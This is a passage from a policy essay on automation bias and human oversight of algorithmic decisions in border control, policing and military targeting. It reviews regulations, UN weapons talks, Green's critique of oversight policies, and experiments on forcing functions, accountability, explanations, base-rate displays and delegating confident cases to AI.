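The Court also ruled out machine learning that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention. It reasoned that if nobody could understand why a program had produced a match, the passenger could not challenge the match effectively in court. A person reviewing the match would have a similar difficulty, since she could compare it with other evidence but not examine the reasons for it. These requirements are more useful against undue deference than a duty merely to involve a person, because an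 inspector can use the criteria and records to find out what a reviewer did.

### Rules for armed forces

The main American rule for weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily and see the system's status, and they must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive's statement of policy does not mention automation bias, and the Arms Control Association notes that the 2023 version again leaves "appropriate levels" undefined.

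The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It waives this requirement for some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. Air defence batteries such as Patriot serve much the same purpose.

The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons. Software that proposes targets to an officer, who then orders a strike with an ordinary missile, seems to fall outside it, although undue deference to that software could also kill people. The directive does not bind other parts of the government either. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic points out in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* that it does not cover the CIA, and that no government-wide policy covers autonomous weapons in policing or border control.

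The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) is broader and covers military AI in general. According to Kahn and colleagues, nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. It urges states to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration is not legally binding, and it relies on training but does not specify how states should check whether it worked.

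Countries have also negotiated over autonomous weapons under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Under their draft of May 2025, states were to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias as much as possible. The expert group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) has "prevent and mitigate" instead, a change listed in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report Vol 14 No 1*. The older wording gave states a reason to look for the bias, although "prevent" sounds stronger. A state can run a course for operators and claim to have prevented the bias, but detecting it requires testing what they do when the machine is wrong.

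The clause was never a settled legal duty. UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* explains that the group had to draft elements of an instrument without deciding what kind it would be. The measures on bias also came in a section introduced with the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations", which Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked delegates to delete so that the measures could become binding.

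The talks ended in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the resulting text still affirmed the need for human control and judgement, but that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes that weakened it. The text no longer referred to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Human Rights Watch does not list the clause on automation bias among the cuts, but it may also have been removed. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* (2026), citing a Washington Post report, states that the text also dropped a requirement for a person to verify AI-selected targets before a strike.

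A duty of human judgement is harder to carry out without reliable, traceable systems, because an operator cannot learn when to doubt a machine that fails unpredictably. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that states agreed in November only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Decisions under the treaty need consensus, so one country can block a binding rule.

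### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green, whose experiment with Yiling Chen on pretrial risk scores appeared earlier, examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. His argument runs roughly as follows:

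1. The policies assume that reviewers can notice when an algorithm is wrong and correct it.
2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
3. The policies therefore do not provide the protection they promise.
4. The promise nevertheless makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms.
5. When an algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can shift the blame to the reviewer.

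Green concludes that governments should stop relying on human oversight as their main safeguard. Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review this justification before the agency adopts the algorithm.

The claim that people cannot review automated results reliably is well supported. Participants who saw Green and Chen's risk score made worse predictions than the score alone, and London police stopped more wrong people than right ones after checking face matches. But child protection staff in Allegheny County caught some miscalculated scores, and reviewers of passenger data caught some false matches. Reviewers therefore sometimes help, but a legislator has no reason to assume that they will help enough.

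Green's conclusion can hold even if reviewers correct some errors. Suppose a tool is wrong about 1,000 of 10,000 people, and a city council will accept no more than 300 errors. The council approves the tool because an official assures it that reviewers will correct 80 per cent of the errors, leaving 200. In fact they correct 20 per cent, leaving 800. The reviewers have spared 200 people from an error, but the council has approved a tool it would have rejected if it had known how few errors they would correct. Whether people are worse off than before depends on how many errors officials made without the tool.

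The claim that oversight makes flawed tools acceptable is harder to test, because we seldom know what a government would have done without it. *State v. Loomis* (2016) is a helpful case, in which Eric Loomis challenged the use of the COMPAS risk score in his sentencing because its weights were secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score as long as it did not determine the sentence, and required written warnings about its limits. The court permitted the tool partly because the judge kept discretion over the sentence. That fits Green's argument well, though the court may have been right if judges do give the score limited weight.

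### The Joint Research Centre experiment

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment on whether human reviewers correct for discrimination by an AI system, as lawmakers hope they will. In the experiment, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some saw recommendations from a "generic" system that discriminated, and others saw recommendations from a system programmed to be fair. The researchers then interviewed some of the participants and held workshops with experts on fair AI and with policymakers.

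Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Choices made with the fair system were less biased by gender, although participants' own prejudices still affected those choices. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers found that participants needed guidance on when to override the system.

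An invented example shows why following both systems equally often is a problem. Suppose overseers choose between an equally qualified man and woman in each of 100 pairs, and the discriminatory system recommends the man in 70. If the overseers follow its advice 80 per cent of the time, whether or not it is fair, they will choose the man in 62 pairs (56 on its advice and 6 against it). This reduces the discrimination slightly, but no more than random disagreement at the same rate would. To remove it, they would have to reverse the system's choice of the man in 20 more pairs than its choice of the woman.

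They would have struggled to tell which 20, because choosing a well-qualified man over a well-qualified woman looks reasonable in any single pair. The bias becomes visible only when someone counts across many pairs. So the experiment is strong evidence against relying on case-by-case review to catch discrimination, but weaker evidence about errors that are visible in one file, such as a conviction that belongs to somebody else. Bankers and recruiters also have different duties from police officers, who in theory must put the law ahead of their employer's convenience.

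### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave the claim about blame its well-known name in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, blame falls on an operator who had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and its makers.

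One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel went out when the system sent the signal to close it, whether or not it had closed. The operators thought the valve had closed, and early accounts put much of the blame on them. Similarly, an agency might give an officer 200 alerts to check in a shift and then find her name in the log beside the one that led to a wrongful arrest. A law that requires her approval produces this record, whatever her chances of spotting the mistake.

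An operator can still be at fault. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the operator was looking at her phone. Federal investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for weak supervision and for doing too little about operators' "automation complacency". Prosecutors charged only the operator. She was partly to blame because she could have watched the road, but Uber had given her a job in which people predictably stop watching. To judge fairly how much a reviewer was to blame for a police or military error, investigators would likewise need to consider how much time, information and authority she had.

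### What review can still do

Human reviewers are worth keeping because they catch the occasional error and because a person who is about to lose her liberty needs someone to talk to. The preamble to the Law Enforcement Directive says that the right to human intervention should let people express their point of view, obtain an explanation and challenge the decision. For example, a traveller can tell an officer that a seizure at her old address involved a previous tenant, and the officer can check the dates.

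Such a conversation answers part of Green's objection, because the person affected brings evidence the software never had and the officer no longer has to find the mistake unaided. But the officer still has to listen, and Robert Dillon was arrested even after he told a policeman about the scar on his face. The person also has to know about the score, and ICE did not show its detention assessments to migrants or their lawyers.

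Law can also make review testable by requiring agencies to record what reviewers looked at, how they decided and how often they corrected known errors. The ruling on passenger data partly does this through its criteria and records. This reply is close to Green's proposal, which would allow oversight that an agency had shown to work. The remaining disagreement is about timing, since someone who wants to improve the present rules might let an agency use a tool while it tests its reviewers, whereas Green would require the evidence first. Requiring evidence first seems right for detention and the use of force, where errors are hard to undo, but excessive for a score that only decides whose suitcase is checked again.

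### The dispute in Congress

In Washington, the argument is now mostly about military AI. On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on how military AI affects human rights. The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), raised the possible erosion of "meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions" and named decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons. According to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026), witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The five listed witnesses came from advocacy groups, policy institutes and a university, and none came from the Pentagon.

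The Pentagon had stated its position in June, in response to a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. An official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This could be true and still not answer the witnesses, because an officer can approve every strike while giving almost no thought to some of them.

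The same report described targeting guidance, revised in April without public disclosure, that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Officers would then have to notice when to stop an action instead of approving it beforehand. Skitka's students and Parasuraman's volunteers were poor at noticing when automation failed, so the change could increase omission errors even if the software became more accurate. The guidance acknowledges that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal problems.

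Both sides accept that the rules need work, but for different reasons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told a Senate hearing in May that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He cited enemy capabilities, lessons from the war with Iran and defences that must react within seconds. A presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise its autonomous weapons policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report.

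A week after the September hearing, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials with the opposite worry, that the department had put adopting AI ahead of governing it and that faulty operations may have resulted (Briseño, 2026). An inquiry could examine records of how long officers spent on targets that software had proposed, what other evidence they opened and which proposals they rejected. Without those records, Congress can establish that a person approved a strike but not whether that person had a real chance to stop a wrong one.

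## Which changes in training and design reduce undue deference?

Anything that makes people distrust a machine will make them follow its mistakes less often, but it can also make them reject correct advice. Suppose an aid gives wrong advice in 50 of 1,000 cases. Officers correct 10 of those errors and reject correct advice 10 times, so they make 50 wrong decisions. After a stern lecture about faulty software, they correct 25 errors but reject correct advice 60 times, so they make 85 wrong decisions. A good trial of a remedy has to count both kinds of error, and some of the best-known trials counted only one.

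### Deciding first, or waiting for the answer

An officer who sees a score of 8 before she speaks to a traveller may spend the conversation looking for reasons to agree with it. If she records her own view before seeing the score, she can compare the two, and the agency can measure how much she relies on the score.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this along with two other "cognitive forcing functions", a term from medicine for devices such as checklists that interrupt a quick judgement and make someone think. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one of similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, but on a quarter of the questions it picked the wrong ingredient to replace. Some participants saw its suggestion at once. Others answered first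 and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced deference to wrong suggestions, but people who used them did no better overall. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and about 67 per cent of the time with a forcing design. People therefore seem to have caught more of the AI's mistakes but also rejected more of its good advice. A forcing design could still be worthwhile for a face match that might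 lead to an arrest, where following a wrong answer does far more harm than doubting a right one.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment provides no evidence that deciding first works better than waiting. An officer who sees a traveller every two minutes handles 240 in an eight-hour shift, so a 30-second wait for each would add two hours. Deciding first may add less time if the officer would have formed a view anyway.

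People who liked and trusted the system less tended to do better when it was wrong, so an agency that chose a design based on staff preference might well pick the wrong one. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which concerns AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can add to people's mental load and make them perform worse.

Gentler prompts may have no effect. In one of Skitka's flight-simulator studies, half of the 144 students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the automated aid. The experimenters also told one group that they must check each instruction against the gauges and the map. Neither measure significantly reduced omission or commission errors.

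### Having to explain a decision

People who expect to answer for a decision have a reason to check it. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick made some students accountable for how they handled a simulated flight. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Holding analysts accountable only for how quickly they clear a queue would probably not have the same effect.

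In an experiment by Mosier and colleagues, making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect, although pilots who already felt accountable made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same link between feeling accountable and making fewer errors among students. Professional pilots may already feel so responsible for their aircraft that an experimenter's announcement adds little. If so, making experienced officers accountable may also help them less than it helped students.

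Other researchers have designed experiments with tasks closer to official work. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment on this question in which 52 students did simulated combat identification with an aid that was either 60 or 80 per cent reliable. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat describe a new version of their Dutch teacher experiment, designed to test whether accountability also reduces selective adherence.

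Accountability can easily make deference worse. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of the psychological research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful thought mainly when people learn in advance that they will have to explain how they reached a decision to someone whose opinion they don't know. An officer who knows that her supervisor likes to see high scores acted on can satisfy him most easily by acting on them.

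Many agencies ask for reasons only when staff override a score, which gives staff a motive to agree with it. A fairer approach would be to ask officers to explain randomly chosen decisions, whether or not they followed the score. At 15 minutes per decision, explaining ten a week would take an officer and her supervisor two and a half hours each. That seems reasonable for detention decisions but rather long for decisions about suitcases.

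### Explanations that persuade

A machine can give reasons that sound good for a wrong answer, so its explanations may not expose bad reasoning, though designers often hope they will.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2020) asked more than 1,500 online participants to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from an American law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Some participants saw its recommendation and confidence level. Others also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted passages for the reviews or a short argument for the test questions.

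With the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks compared with showing confidence alone. They made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate when it was wrong on the beer reviews and test questions. They did not have this second effect on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes there and learned to ignore it.

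Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the argument for the other answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve. Someone who suspects an answer is wrong still has to work out the right one. A border officer who reads that "the evidence is mixed" may trust the 8 less but know no more about what is in the suitcase.

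Explanations, one of the few remedies researchers have tried on working police, had no significant effect on officers' trust in the Dutch escape-route experiment. A more useful explanation might give the officer a fact she can check. For example, if the screen shows that the score counts a seizure at a particular address in March 2019, she can ask the traveller when he lived there. She can do little except believe an explanation that mentions only an unusual travel pattern.

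### Confidence and base rates

Showing a system's uncertainty should help people recognise when to think harder. This works only if the system's confidence is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70 per cent of the predictions it makes with 70 per cent confidence are correct. The language model that Bansal and colleagues used for the reviews was accurate but badly calibrated, so they had to correct its confidence figures before showing them to anyone.

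The evidence that confidence figures reduce deference is thin. In the meals experiment, people did not do significantly better when the screen also warned that the AI was unsure. Bansal and colleagues gave confidence figures to everyone who had help from the AI, so their experiment cannot isolate the figures' effect. About a fifth of the participants whose comments they analysed mentioned using the figures. Some had a personal cut-off, such as trusting the AI only above 85 per cent, which gives no protection against mistakes the AI makes with high confidence.

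The evidence on how to present base rates is better. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave students problems that required combining a base rate with a test result. The students reasoned correctly in 16 per cent of the problems when the numbers were probabilities and in 46 per cent when they were counts, such as "8 out of every 10".

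The officer's screen could replace the red "8" with a sentence like "Of 100 travellers with this score, about 4 had undeclared goods." This is easy to display and would stop her reading the score as 80 per cent. It might also lead her to dismiss the score, even though 4 per cent is eight times the average risk, so the sentence should probably give the average too. Students given textbook problems had all the numbers they needed, but an agency can state these figures honestly only if it has searched enough travellers, including some whom the system did not flag.

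### Practising on the machine's mistakes

In the study that tested the "Verify" prompt, the experimenters taught one group of students about automation bias before they flew, including what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. These students followed an average of 2.59 of the aid's six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training and 3.31 for students who were told to verify everything but weren't given the explanation.

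The short briefing reduced how often the students followed wrong instructions by about a third, but they still followed more than two-fifths of them. It had no effect on omission errors, perhaps because a silent failure gives no wrong instruction that could remind someone of the warning. The students also flew straight after their training, so the experiment cannot show whether an officer would remember any of it six months later.

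Letting people experience an automated aid's failures may work better than describing them. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 people run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the relevant information before accepting a diagnosis. Because the study had so few participants, it provides stronger evidence for increased checking than for fewer mistakes.

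Armed forces are unusually well placed to train people this way because they can require staff to practise and can set the procedures staff follow. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that this control could put them ahead of the commercial sector in managing the risks of AI. The argument is reasonable, but she offers no trial to support it, and the comparison of West Point cadets with civilians cannot show what the cadets' training contributed.

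Training on failures can also create too much distrust. If an aid fails in one of every five practice cases but only one of every hundred real ones, trainees may learn to reject a tool that would have helped them. Instructors can make failures more common in practice than in real use, since trainees would otherwise see very few, but they should tell trainees how rare real failures are and what kinds of cases they tend to affect.

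### Test images in baggage scans

Airports give screeners ongoing practice of this kind while they work. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, a message tells her that it was a test, and she can look at the bag again without the fake item. The software also tells her when she has missed one, which she rarely learns in ordinary screening.

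The images should also counteract the tendency to miss things that almost never appear. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried several ways of reducing this tendency in laboratory volunteers, and most failed. But volunteers missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of searching in which targets were common and they learned after each image whether they had been right.

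The volunteers had become readier to say that they saw a target, but no better at distinguishing targets from harmless objects. That normally means more false alarms, which at an airport would mean more needless bag searches and longer queues. The laboratory result also does not show how much occasional test images help real screeners, because they are a weaker treatment than a burst in which half the images contain a target.

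A fake knife tests whether a screener is paying attention, but not necessarily whether she defers to software. To test deference, an agency would need items that the automated detector gets wrong, such as an explosive it fails to mark. It could test face-matching reviewers in the same way, by adding known false matches to their queue using photographs of its own employees who have consented. If 2 per cent of 5,000 alerts a month were tests, the agency would have 100 known errors, enough to distinguish a team that catches 80 per cent of them from one that catches 60 per cent. The software would have to withdraw each test before anyone acted on it, since a false match radioed to officers could lead them to stop a stranger.

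Test images are the only one of these remedies that security agencies routinely use on their working staff. The trials of forcing designs, briefings on automation bias and practice with failures used students or online volunteers. A trial of accountability used professional pilots, who did not respond to it.

### Giving the confident cases to the machine

These remedies all try to make people better judges of the machine's advice. An agency could instead stop asking people about some cases. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) develops a method for choosing which ones. In the study, about 1,500 Americans saw a calibrated estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that a statement based on Wikipedia was true, then judged the statement themselves. Participants, unlike the AI, could search the web.

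Call the AI's estimate *x*, and let *V(x)* be the probability that a person who sees that estimate judges the statement correctly. A computer that simply followed the AI would be right with probability *x* if it answered "true" and 1 − *x* if it answered "false". To get the most statements right, the designer should use this rule:

*automate the case if max(x, 1 − x) > V(x); otherwise give it to a person*

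The rule gave people the statements with AI estimates between 33 and 69 per cent and automated the rest. When the AI's estimate was 81 per cent, for example, following it would be right 81 per cent of the time, compared with about 79 per cent for people. When the estimate was 57 per cent, the AI was only slightly better than chance, and people were right about 64 per cent of the time.

A second experiment compared five arrangements:

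| Arrangement | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rounded estimates | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without it | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its estimate | 74.9% |

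The last arrangement also cut the average time people spent on each statement from about 45 seconds to 20. Showing people the AI's estimate for the cases left to them added almost no benefit. Rounded estimates worked as well as exact ones. This is mildly reassuring for agencies that use bands, although participants saw the actual average probability for each band rather than a red label.

People did worse than the AI on cases where it was confident because they gave it too little weight, the opposite of automation bias. They spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was at 50 per cent, but Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this did little damage. The main problem was that people were too sure of their own judgement. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 per cent were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy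 by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. Earlier work with radiologists found the reverse, so border officers might have either problem.

As AI improves, people have less to add. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model with web access, would get 86.4 per cent of the statements right on its own. Accuracy would rise to 86.7 per cent if people decided the 13.9 per cent of cases that the rule would give them, but fall to 83.0 per cent if they decided every case with the model's advice. These figures are predictions, and they assume that people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to the old one's. If the predictions are right, requiring a person to make every decision would cause more errors than it prevented, at least in fact-checking.

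### Would this suit a border or a detention centre?

About two-thirds of the statements were true, whereas security targets are rare. The traveller with an 8 has about a 4 per cent chance of carrying undeclared goods, so a system built to be right as often as possible would wave her through, along with almost everybody else. An agency would have to weigh the two errors:

*search if x × loss from a missed carrier > (1 − x) × loss from a needless search*

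If missing a carrier is 50 times as bad as a needless search, the threshold for inspection falls just below 2 per cent, and the system would send her to inspection. The doubtful cases worth an officer's time would then be those near 2 per cent rather than 50. The method can use these weights, but the agency would have to measure how well officers judge travellers at that level of risk. To estimate the share of carriers they catch to within 5 percentage points, it would need about 350 carriers, which at 2 per cent means searching around 17,500 travellers.

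Automation is easier to defend when another check follows, as when an explosives alarm automatically triggers a bag inspection. Automatic clearance is riskier because smugglers may learn which kinds of traveller the agency never searches, so it would have to search some low-scoring travellers at random. Automatic detention has no quick check like the bag inspection or the random searches.

Kahn gives a military example in which people do better by not intervening. During a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick because a computer sets the angle of climb more reliably than they can. But the Navy can measure whether an aircraft has cleared the deck, and it has launched many aircraft. No comparable record exists for deciding whether a man in a surveillance video is a combatant.

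When Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent fact-checking errors, they found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. Security agencies' data is much less reliable. A model's high-confidence predictions of arrests may mainly reflect where the police patrol, and the rule would then automate those cases.
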